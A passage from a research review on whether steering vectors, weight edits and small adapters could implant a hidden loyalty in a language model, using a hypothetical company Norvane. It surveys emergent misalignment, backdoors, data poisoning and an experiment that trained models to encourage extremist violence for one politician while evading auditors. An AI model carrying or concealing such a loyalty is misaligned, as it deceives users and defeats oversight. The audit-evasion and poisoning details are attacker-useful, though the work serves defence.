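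*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few directions in a model's activations are so sensitive that a small push along them has large and erratic effects. Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lies along these directions, but that part causes a disproportionate share of the disruption when the model writes. Removing it improved free-form writing in all 25 conditions tested, on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. This makes the push steadier, but the model still gets the same push in every conversation.

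Transfer to new tasks matters more for breadth. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made 36 vectors for writing styles using general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then had the steered models write emails and summaries. Many styles weakened considerably, especially in summaries, though a few grew stronger. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a different AI judge rated the new tasks on a different scale.

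Steering worked best for styles that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone. Rhyme and the screenplay format, which affect some parts of a text more than others, had some of the worst results. A careful loyalty would be similarly uneven, since it might change two sentences of a report and leave the rest alone. When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors, each trait became weaker and the text less coherent. An attacker who tried to build a loyalty from several vectors, say for warmth, caution and secrecy, might have the same problem.

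### Character traits, public figures and parties

Subbiah and colleagues computed their vectors with a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for *persona vectors*, directions that represent character traits. One AI model writes instructions that encourage or discourage a trait, along with questions whose answers could show it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't match the instruction given. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers. Chen and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

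A sycophantic model, like a loyal one, favours somebody, but that somebody is the user, who is present in every conversation. A vector for loyalty to Norvane would also have to specify whom the model should favour.

A fixed push along such a vector can change what a model does as well as how it talks. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) computed an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model divide $100 with another player. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with a fairly strong push.

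However, the model's decisions didn't always change in line with its words. In a game about making amends, the strongest steering tripled the model's altruism rating but raised its payment by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the model sounded more forgiving but made less forgiving choices in several games. In one, it talked about rebuilding trust but sent the other player only about $30. A model steered towards Norvane could likewise praise the company while making choices that hurt it.

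A steering vector can also change a different trait from the one it is named for. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits in a model that uses tools. All five mainly made the model more autonomous, and the persistence vector affected autonomy more than twice as much as persistence. The autonomy vector cut the share of tool calls that asked the user a question from 78% to 5%, and raised the share that ran code from zero to 48%. Steering can therefore change how a model carries out a task, but these vectors did not cleanly separate the traits. Favouring Norvane is much closer to favouring suppliers in general than persistence is to autonomy, so a vector meant to produce the first may also produce the second.

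Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
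| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for general dispositions but poorly when the model also had to draw on particular knowledge. A loyal model would need both a disposition and knowledge of its principal, though this wasn't a test of loyalty, because imitating Curie is not the same as favouring her. Steered answers were also less relevant than prompted ones, with average relevance scores of 44.0 and about 80 respectively, and their relevance fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

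The closest thing to a test of allegiance is *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. The difference between the two parties' average activations ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one only 71.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A trained probe did so 94.5% of the time. Party was therefore easy to read from the activations, but the difference of averages missed much of that information.

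Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 sentences on contested issues. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when it was steered left. When steered right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the quotation to a real Republican congressman, though Tam could not trace it to him.

The push affected many issues, and the model chose arguments and spokesmen to suit each side, so this is more than warmth towards a name. But all the sentences concerned subjects on which the parties have well-known positions, so the model could write what a partisan would write. It did not have to work out what would help a party in an unfamiliar situation, or whether to hold back. The push also did not always favour the intended side. When the sentence was about repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal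 whether Tam pushed it left or right. Readers could easily check an invented quotation from a real politician, so this behaviour would be hard to conceal.

### Making the stored change depend on the text

A constant push may be too crude, so *Steer2Edit* stores one that varies by component. It compares a steering vector with the average output of each attention head and each feed-forward neuron. It then strengthens components whose output already points along the vector, weakens those whose output points against it, and leaves alone those whose match is below a threshold.

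Each change has rank one and follows the scaling formula above, with a separate value of a for each component. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, *Steer2Edit* outperformed the strongest ordinary steering method by 17.2% on resisting jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. None of these tests involved favouring anyone. The method also shares scaling's main limit, which is that it has nothing to strengthen if no component writes along a Norvane direction.

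Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, make the push depend on the activations themselves. They train a probe to score how strongly an activation x shows a trait, then move x in the direction that raises the score fastest. For an ordinary linear probe, that direction is the same everywhere. Theirs contains squares and products of the activations, represented by a symmetric matrix P, so the direction changes with x:

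x′ = x + α(2Px + w) = (I + 2αP)x + αw

Here α sets the strength, w is a fixed vector and I is the identity matrix. An editor can multiply the first part into the matrix that produced x and put the second part in a bias. Zhu and Khalili prove that this is impossible for any more complicated smooth score. A score with cubic terms, for example, would need extra computation at every token.

A small example shows how this goes beyond scaling. Let the first number in x measure how much a text concerns buying equipment and the second how much the model favours Norvane. Set α to 1 and w to zero, and choose P so that 2P swaps the two numbers. A purchasing question at (2, 0) moves to (2, 2), while the poem about the sea stays at (0, 0). The edit therefore creates favour for Norvane where there was none, but only in texts about buying equipment. Because P is symmetric, the edit also makes texts that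 favour Norvane register as purchases. A novel that mentions Norvane kindly moves from (0, 2) to (2, 2), so the model processes it partly as a purchase. A rank-one adapter avoids this because it can respond to one direction and write along another.

The example assumes that the model has a direction for favouring Norvane, and it covers only purchases. Covering the wastewater law would also require the model to have a direction for "this would help Norvane". The same requirement was an obstacle for factual edits.

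Zhu and Khalili's gains are modest. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 7B gave true answers 41.6% of the time with their method, compared with 39.5% for a plain difference of averages. A combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 18.8 to 20.4. That score fell to 13.5 when they replaced the varying push with its average over the training examples, so the variation mattered to their method. The varying push also affected sycophancy more than a constant push did, but it made little difference to whether the model accepts correction. They did not test whether the method can make a model favour a person or organisation.

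More generally, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small changes to a feed-forward block's weights and small pushes to its activations have closely related effects. They argue that the best place for a push is the running vector at the end of a layer, where it can also make up for changes to attention. They trained small pushes there that depend on the text and came, on average, within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. This required training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model contains.

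So a push doesn't have to be weak if it varies with the text and is learned in training. But these tests measured task accuracy, not character or allegiance, and the equivalence holds only for small changes. A varying push to the running vector is also hard to store in the weights. Zhu and Khalili point out that this vector passes from one layer to the next without going through a matrix, so there is no matrix there to fold the push into. A constant push is easy to store at that point, but it can't adapt to the text.

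### Subtracting one trained model from another

In 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed computing the direction from weights instead of activations. An editor fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding a multiple of this difference to the original model's weights should strengthen the behaviour. For Norvane, one copy might learn to favour the company and the other to favour its competitors. Anything both copies learned, such as how to discuss pumps, would largely cancel out.

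The result is a change to the matrices, so its effect varies with the text the model is processing. The change can also include whatever was learned from the two training sets about when and how to act. The arithmetic adds none of this, so the editor needs examples of loyal behaviour in many situations, as someone poisoning the training data would.

An attacker might try to train a loyal model once, extract a fixed vector from it, and add that vector to clean copies. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did something similar with bad behaviour. It took models fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples, averaged the difference between their activations and the original model's on the same prompts, and added the result to the original model. This induced emergent misalignment, so a fixed vector can have broad effects if it comes from a trained model. But emergent misalignment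 is much easier to produce this way than loyalty would be, because it has no principal and needs no restraint.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert a weight difference into a single steering vector. They calculate how a model's activations begin to shift as the difference is gradually added, then average that shift over many texts. Averaging loses the variation between texts, and the more the shift varies, the larger the error can be. Their vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than those from existing steering methods, but averaging would work especially badly for a well-hidden loyalty. Suppose a loyal model's activations shift by 10 units in the one conversation in a hundred where Norvane has something to gain, and not at all in the others. The averaged vector would push by 0.1 units in every conversation, which is too weak in that one and unnecessary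 in the rest.

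## Why can a very small adapter change a model's whole character?

Unlike an averaged vector, an adapter can have a different effect on each text. Researchers have found that even the smallest possible adapter, trained on one narrow subject, can change how a model behaves on many other subjects. If an attacker could choose that wider change, an adapter might be enough to make the model broadly loyal.

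### How an adapter changes a layer

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt GPT-3 to new tasks without retraining and storing all 175 billion weights each time. They froze the original matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input vector x, the layer then computes

h = Wx + BAx

The person training the adapter chooses its rank, r. The matrix A has r rows and turns the input into r numbers, which the matrix B, with r columns, turns into an output vector. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 on the tasks they tried, even though the model's vectors contain 12,288 numbers.

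After training, an operator can keep the adapter in a separate file and load it when needed, or add BA to W permanently. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the model runs at its original speed. Merging also means an attacker doesn't have to leave a separate file for someone to find.

At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, which gives

BAx = (aᵀx)b

A rank-one adapter adds a fixed direction b to the layer's output, scaled by aᵀx, which measures how far the input x points along a. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes such an adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. A ROME edit has the same form, but an adapter's a and b can be trained on thousands of examples instead of one fact.

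In the purchasing example, the first number in x stands for buying equipment and the second for favouring Norvane. Let W be the identity matrix, a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1). A purchasing question at (2, 0) moves to (2, 2), and the poem about the sea stays at (0, 0). With the condition, the novel that mentions Norvane kindly also stays at (0, 2), whereas the symmetric edit moved it.

The condition is crude because the push is proportional to aᵀx, so it reverses when aᵀx is negative. A text at (−1, 0) would move to (−1, −1), and the model would turn against Norvane. A higher rank allows several such pushes, each with its own direction and condition.

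### What trained adapters add in practice

An adapter's effect on a model can vary with the text, but after training it may vary little. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in choices that never labelled either option as risky, and it could later describe itself as a risk-taker. In another, it learned the distances and directions between various cities and "City 12345", and it could later sometimes name the real city that the code stood for.

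Wang and colleagues then looked at adapters on a single layer. They recorded the vector that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these vectors lay along the same line, so an adapter that could have used 64 directions mostly used one. Plain steering vectors trained on the same tasks did at least as well as the adapters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents a concept such as risk-taking and uses it for many purposes, so pushing the model towards that concept affects all those uses.

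They also trained a backdoor that made the model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. To their surprise, adding the same steering vector at the last token of every prompt was enough. On new examples of the same kind, the model almost always took risks when the trigger was present and chose the safe option when it was absent. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes the model's attention queries so that attention picks up a signal from the trigger. Restoring the original queries stopped the backdoor from working.

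A model can therefore supply a condition that the added vector doesn't contain. A fixed push towards Norvane would also need the model to do this. But the backdoor's condition was a known trigger in the prompt, and recognising that a draft law on wastewater would help a pump company takes more than detecting a trigger.

Image generators give further evidence of how much a constant push can do. Meral and colleagues took six image generators that developers had improved with reinforcement learning, and trained fixed steering vectors to imitate the improved versions. These vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement. Vectors made by averaging the change in activations recovered only 12% to 79%, so much of the success came from fitting the vectors to the improved model's output. The experiment shows how a model's existing computations can turn one constant push into a different effect for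 each prompt, though it tested picture quality in image generators, not loyalty in language models.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

The best-known case of a small change with wide effects is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In these answers, it said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended crimes.

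An AI judge scored each answer for alignment and coherence. It rated 20% of the answers to a selected set of questions as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure rose to about 50% for GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on the questions, however. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

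In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class. Training on these examples did not produce similar misconduct, so they concluded that the intent implied by the examples mattered more than the code. Nadaf did not find this difference in the judged answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

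In 2025, Turner and colleagues made the effect easier to study with three new sets of examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these sets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and that the effect appeared in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Turner and colleagues also found that a single rank-one adapter on one layer was enough to cause it.

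Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, repeated this with Qwen2.5 14B, using an adapter that changed one matrix in the feed-forward block of one of the model's 48 layers. Epifano trained it on 6,849 items of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chats, then asked the model 56 unrelated questions, 20 times each. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Averaged over three training runs, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect in this model, at ranks 1 and 32. However, they found that the speed at which it seemed to reverse depended on the length of the corrective answers.

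Epifano's result suggests that the model learned little from the bad examples. When Epifano deleted half of them and trained for the same number of steps, the rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. If the model had been learning the misconduct piece by piece, the rate should have fallen further. The ordinary chats, which made up half the original data, also didn't confine the bad behaviour to medicine. An attacker who wanted a model to favour Norvane only at the right moments would probably include many ordinary conversations too, but this experiment suggests that they may not be enough to prevent favouritism at other times.

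### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could fit the medical examples by giving bad advice about medicine alone or about everything. The narrow solution requires the model to recognise medical questions and answer them badly, while the broad solution only requires the bad answers. In a rank-one adapter, the vector b could carry the tendency to give harmful advice, and the vector a would have to respond specifically to medical questions to confine that tendency to medicine.

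According to Epifano's summary, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that a narrow solution exists, but the model learned it only when the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's output. The broad solution was more stable and more efficient.

Nadaf offers evidence that the broad change uses something already in the model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the model's representation of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and extracted four directions from each. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

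Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, although it comes from a single model. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

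Emergently misaligned models may not all share one direction. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of bad examples and found very similar misalignment directions, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found this only among training sets with a similar format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

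Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were farther from the training examples. They tested 822 prompts and measured distance in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set. Models that were merely told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character.

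If a model learned to favour Norvane from examples about pump tenders, its loyalty might be strong in other tenders and weak in a summary of the wastewater law. More varied examples could make the loyalty broader. When Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subject areas, the misalignment became broader rather than weaker.

### Does a low rank make the change broader?

FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed that adapters cause broad misalignment because they limit how training can change a model. *LoRA* allows changes in only a few directions, so training may be unable to build a specific skill for writing insecure code. Training may instead strengthen a character already in the model that would write such code. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) calls this "method-acting".

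If this is right, misalignment should be low at the lowest ranks, where the adapter learns little, and at the highest, where it can learn the specific skill. The researchers trained adapters at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each, on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model specialised in programming. The adapters fitted the insecure code better as the rank rose, but misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell.

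The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only around 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one asking what the model would wish for and one about making money quickly. Some misalignment remained at high ranks. Fitting ranks above 192 into memory also required compressing the model, which could have affected those results.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a different pattern in the general-purpose version of the same model. They also trained on insecure code, and sampled 800 answers at each rank:

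| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Misalignment was highest at rank 1, where FAR AI expected an adapter to learn too little. Rank 64, close to FAR AI's peak, gave the lowest rate among the adapters. Full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, lowered the rate to about 0.3%. Both experiments suggest that a large enough adapter can learn to write insecure code without much general misconduct, but their results differ on which rank produces the most misalignment.

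Neither shows that a low rank generally makes a change broad. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their test on versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit rank, yet when they used it to train the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned.

Their explanation is that insecure code lies far from general misconduct in the model's representations, so a model with enough capacity learns it separately. Bad medical advice lies closer, and learning it produces general misconduct even without a tight limit on capacity. An attacker therefore couldn't rely on a lower rank to turn a habit of recommending Norvane's pumps into a general loyalty. The result would depend on whether the model represents the habit as part of something broader.

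### Choosing the character

Emergent misalignment is a side effect, but an attacker would want to choose the broad change. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show in *Open Character Training* that this is possible. They trained 11 characters into three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Some characters were mainly styles, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others involved values, such as a loving assistant, one devoted to humanity's flourishing, and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

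About ten first-person statements described each character, such as a humorous assistant's remark that it likes to tease gently. A larger model received these statements and answered a range of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts normally. Training then made the model more likely to give the in-character answers and less likely to give its normal ones.

In a second stage, the partly trained model wrote its own training material, consisting of 10,000 reflections on its character, including biographies and letters, and 2,000 conversations with itself. This material added details missing from the original ten statements. For example, one model invented a new meaning for the name "Llama" to suit its relaxed personality.

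Maiya and colleagues compared the trained characters with characters created by system prompts and by steering. They had the models answer 500 prompts, then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They used a classifier to try to identify the character from each answer. Prompted characters often disappeared, leaving an ordinary helpful assistant. Steered characters were much more robust than prompted ones in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained characters were the most robust on average.

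The second stage clearly helped when the conversation began out of character. In this test, the original model gave the first answer, the user asked for more, and the trained model had to continue. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's score for Llama was 0.79 after the first stage alone and 0.95 after both. The trained characters also wrote more coherently. Depending on the model, a judge preferred their answers to steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons and to prompted ones in 57% to 93%.

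Maiya and colleagues used rank-64 adapters in both stages and then merged them. An adapter can therefore hold a chosen character that affects most of what a model writes. But these adapters were much larger than the rank-one adapters that produced emergent misalignment, and Maiya and colleagues didn't compare them with lower-rank adapters or full fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from the adapters rather than the training material, which would probably have produced similar characters in fully fine-tuned models.

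The tests also differ from secret loyalty in that a sarcastic model passed by being recognisably sarcastic in answer to almost any prompt, whereas a secretly loyal model should be indistinguishable from an ordinary one unless Norvane has something to gain. None of the 11 was loyal to a named person or organisation. The saboteur comes closest, because its instructions call for harm that looks like help, but it works against everyone without serving anyone's interests.

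### Is there a ready-made character for loyalty?

These results suggest that a small adapter works largely by selecting a character the model learned in training. The training data includes many villains, reckless advisers and kind doctors. A few thousand examples can select one of them without covering how it would behave in new situations, because the model has already learned that. But no character in the training data is devoted to Norvane, so an adapter would have to create that allegiance, and a change that can only strengthen what the model has already learned may not be able to do so.

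*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives this argument some experimental support. It describes models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned variant. The amount of the misaligned variant in the early training data differed between models. The researchers then trained each model briefly on the misaligned variant of a single task. For a hard task, misalignment spread further when the model had seen more of that variant early on. The ratio of this spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. For an easy task, early exposure made little difference, so familiarity may not always be necessary.

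Loyal agents are common in human writing. Novels, histories and news reports describe courtiers, spies, lobbyists and press secretaries who serve one party, choose when to act and often conceal whom they work for. A model may therefore have learned the devoted agent as a general role, not tied to any particular principal. An adapter would only have to select that role and make Norvane the principal.

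The role seems achievable, since models sided with their clients or supervisors in the experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues and by So and Imas. In both, though, the prompt identified the principal. Wang and colleagues show that training can also attach existing knowledge to an unfamiliar name, because their model linked "City 12345" to a real city. But their steering vectors for this task acted only at the tokens of the code name. The aide's request for a summary of the wastewater law doesn't contain the name Norvane, so the adapter would have to supply the principal as well as the role.

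It would also have to supply the right character. If the model were trained on examples of favouring Norvane, the nearest character it had already learned might be an eager salesman or a defender of business in general. With such a character, it would favour Norvane's competitors too, the same kind of spillover as in the Kim Jong Un example. The attacker could add examples in which the model treats competitors neutrally. But a loyalty has to apply across many subjects while favouring only one party, and the work on emergent misalignment suggests that narrow behaviour is harder to teach than broad behaviour.

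A famous principal would make this easier, because a model may have already learned to play a character loyal to that principal, such as a supporter of a well-known politician. An adapter might then only have to select that character and control when the model shows its loyalty.

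## What happened when researchers trained loyalty to one politician into an adapter?

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether an adapter can make a model loyal to one person. They wanted the model to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even through violence or sabotage, whenever this would benefit a certain politician. In all other conversations, it should act as an ordinary helpful assistant.

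### The training and its counterexamples

Lamerton and Roger trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, using 60,237 conversations written by other AI models. In about 65% of these, the user's extreme views favoured the politician and the assistant encouraged the user to act. The rest were counterexamples, in which the assistant refused. Some lacked the activating situation but otherwise resembled the first group, and others concerned a different politician. A penalty during training kept the models' predictions on ordinary chats close to the original models' predictions.

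Counterexamples teach a model when not to show a behaviour. If every training conversation combines an extremist, a political grievance and the same politician, the data doesn't establish which of these should trigger the encouragement. To measure the counterexamples' effect, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model without them.

They tested the models on conversations from an AI model that had written none of the training data, with new kinds of users, new writing styles and new ways for the conversation to escalate. The loyalty should have appeared in 200 of these conversations. In another 200 the situation was wrong, and in 100 the politician was. An AI judge decided whether each model had shown the loyalty:

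| Model | Showed the loyalty when it should | Held back in the wrong situation | Held back for the wrong politician | Divergence on ordinary chats (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7B without counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |

The judge's labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. In the other five, the judge marked loyalty where the human did not, so the activation rates are probably slightly too high.

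The last column measures how far a trained model's predictions depart from the original's. All of these models diverged by less than 0.006 nats. A divergence of that size would mean that the tokens the original model tends to choose became about 0.6% less likely on average. These changes are tiny, but the models were trained to keep this divergence low on chats from the same collection. An average over ordinary chats would also hide a large change that appears only in rare conversations.

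Lamerton and Roger don't report how often the untrained models encouraged the same extremists. The model's refusals to help supporters of other politicians are therefore better evidence of loyalty than the 70% figure, because a model that had only become more willing to help extremists would have helped those supporters too. Some of the refusals may still have happened because the model had learned which names to refuse, since the test was new in some ways but didn't necessarily include new politicians.

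The model trained without counterexamples, by contrast, gave the trained kind of response to 19% of extreme users who supported another politician, though the judge's errors suggest the true figure is nearer 13%. Most of these failures involved politicians who resembled the target politician. The model responded this way in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about a less similar politician. It also responded this way to 39% of extreme users who opposed the target politician, which is close to the reverse of loyalty. Lamerton and Roger think it had learned to respond to extreme talk about that politician, whichever side the user was on.

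The Kim Jong Un example described this kind of spillover, and the counterexamples nearly eliminated it in these tests. But how selective a model appears depends on the test. Lamerton and Roger's earlier report used new conversations of the same kind as the training data. There, the three main models held back in only 73% to 85% of the situations where they should have, compared with 26% for the model without counterexamples. When Lamerton and Roger read transcripts from the 1.5B and 7B models, they found it hard to tell loyalty to the politician from a general willingness to encourage extremism. The 32B model's responses were more clearly tied to him.

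### Why did a backdoor take so much less training?

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor into the 7B model with the same adapter settings. A fixed sentence about a sunset made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor's success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty reached about 70% after training on the full set of roughly 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour rather than to adapters learning slowly.

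The backdoor shows that an adapter of this size can learn quickly. But the experiment doesn't isolate complexity as the cause. Lamerton and Roger tracked the backdoor's success throughout training but report the loyalty's success only at the end, so the loyalty might have reached 70% after a few thousand conversations and then stopped improving.

The two behaviours differed in harmfulness as well as complexity. Encouraging violence, unlike declaring love for a politician, goes against the safety training that the Qwen models had already received, so even a simple harmful response might take many examples to learn. If so, a preference for Norvane's pumps could be quicker to teach than this loyalty was, because safety training does little to discourage recommending a supplier.

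The figure of 896 also makes the backdoor look easier to train than it was. At around 1,024 examples, the model produced declarations of love in response to 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this error rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 examples. If a backdoor counts as finished only once it rarely activates without its trigger, the gap shrinks from a factor of 67 to less than 4.

A fairer test would train four models, two triggered by a fixed sentence and two by a situation. In each pair, one model would give a harmless reply and the other would encourage extreme action. Measuring all four throughout training would separate the difficulty of recognising a situation from the difficulty of overcoming safety training. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a loyalty that carries over to new situations will need more data than a backdoor, but calls the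 amount uncertain, and the politician experiment doesn't show how much is needed.

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7B models on a mix of poisoned conversations and ordinary chats, with the poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, respectively, of the conversations where it should have, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. All three models remained highly selective. They diverged more from the original model on ordinary chats, by 0.020 to 0.024 nats, perhaps because the added chats contained another chatbot's answers.

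Each of these models processed poisoned conversations about 48,000 times in total, no matter how much ordinary text was mixed in. Large amounts of ordinary text did not stop the models from learning the loyalty, but the experiment cannot show how few poisoned conversations would have been enough.

### What auditors found by questioning the models

An auditor who suspects a loyalty may know very little about it. Lamerton and Roger compared five levels of knowledge, using five scripted techniques at each. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer for it, wrote the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, had it continue raw text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They collected 150 answers per model at each level:

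| What the auditor knew | Detection in the four undiluted models | Detection in the three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The activating situation | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 3.3% to 6.0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Both the situation and the politician | 4.7% to 16.7% | 0.7% to 4.0% |

Models under pressure often invent hidden objectives, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the trained politician, situation and behaviour. They checked every answer the judge flagged. The untrained models produced no matching answers at any level.

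The politician's name helped auditors more than a description of the situation did. This somewhat supports Kwon's suggestion to test likely principals one by one, but an auditor would also need to distinguish the true principal from similar people. Auditors who had full knowledge of the situation and used the scripted techniques revealed the loyalty in 18% of the 7B model's answers when they named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others. Lamerton and Roger expect that testing every plausible combination of principal and situation would take too many resources, so auditors would have to prioritise.

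The loyalty stayed hidden mainly because auditors didn't recreate the rare situations in which the models acted on it. The zeros in the table don't mean that the models were good at lying, since none of the training conversations taught them to deny a loyalty. A model may also be unable to describe a rule that it follows only in rare situations.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic that plays the user and improvises. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level of knowledge. At the first four levels, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the trained models from the untrained ones. With full knowledge, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of the conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B model, 40% with the 32B model and 70% with the model trained without counterexamples.

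Even these rates overstate the effect of training, because untrained models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too. The untrained 1.5B model did so in 70% of its conversations, more often than the trained version. A small model that gives in to a persistent extremist can look loyal to the politician the extremist supports.

The diluted models almost never showed the loyalty when Petri tested them. When Petri had full knowledge, the loyalty appeared in 3 of 20 conversations with the 6.25% model and in none with the other two. Across all five knowledge levels, each model showed it in 0% to 3% of conversations, compared with 55% to 65% of the written test conversations. An attacker who hid poisoned conversations among ordinary ones might therefore produce a loyalty that appears in prepared tests but rarely when a user improvises.

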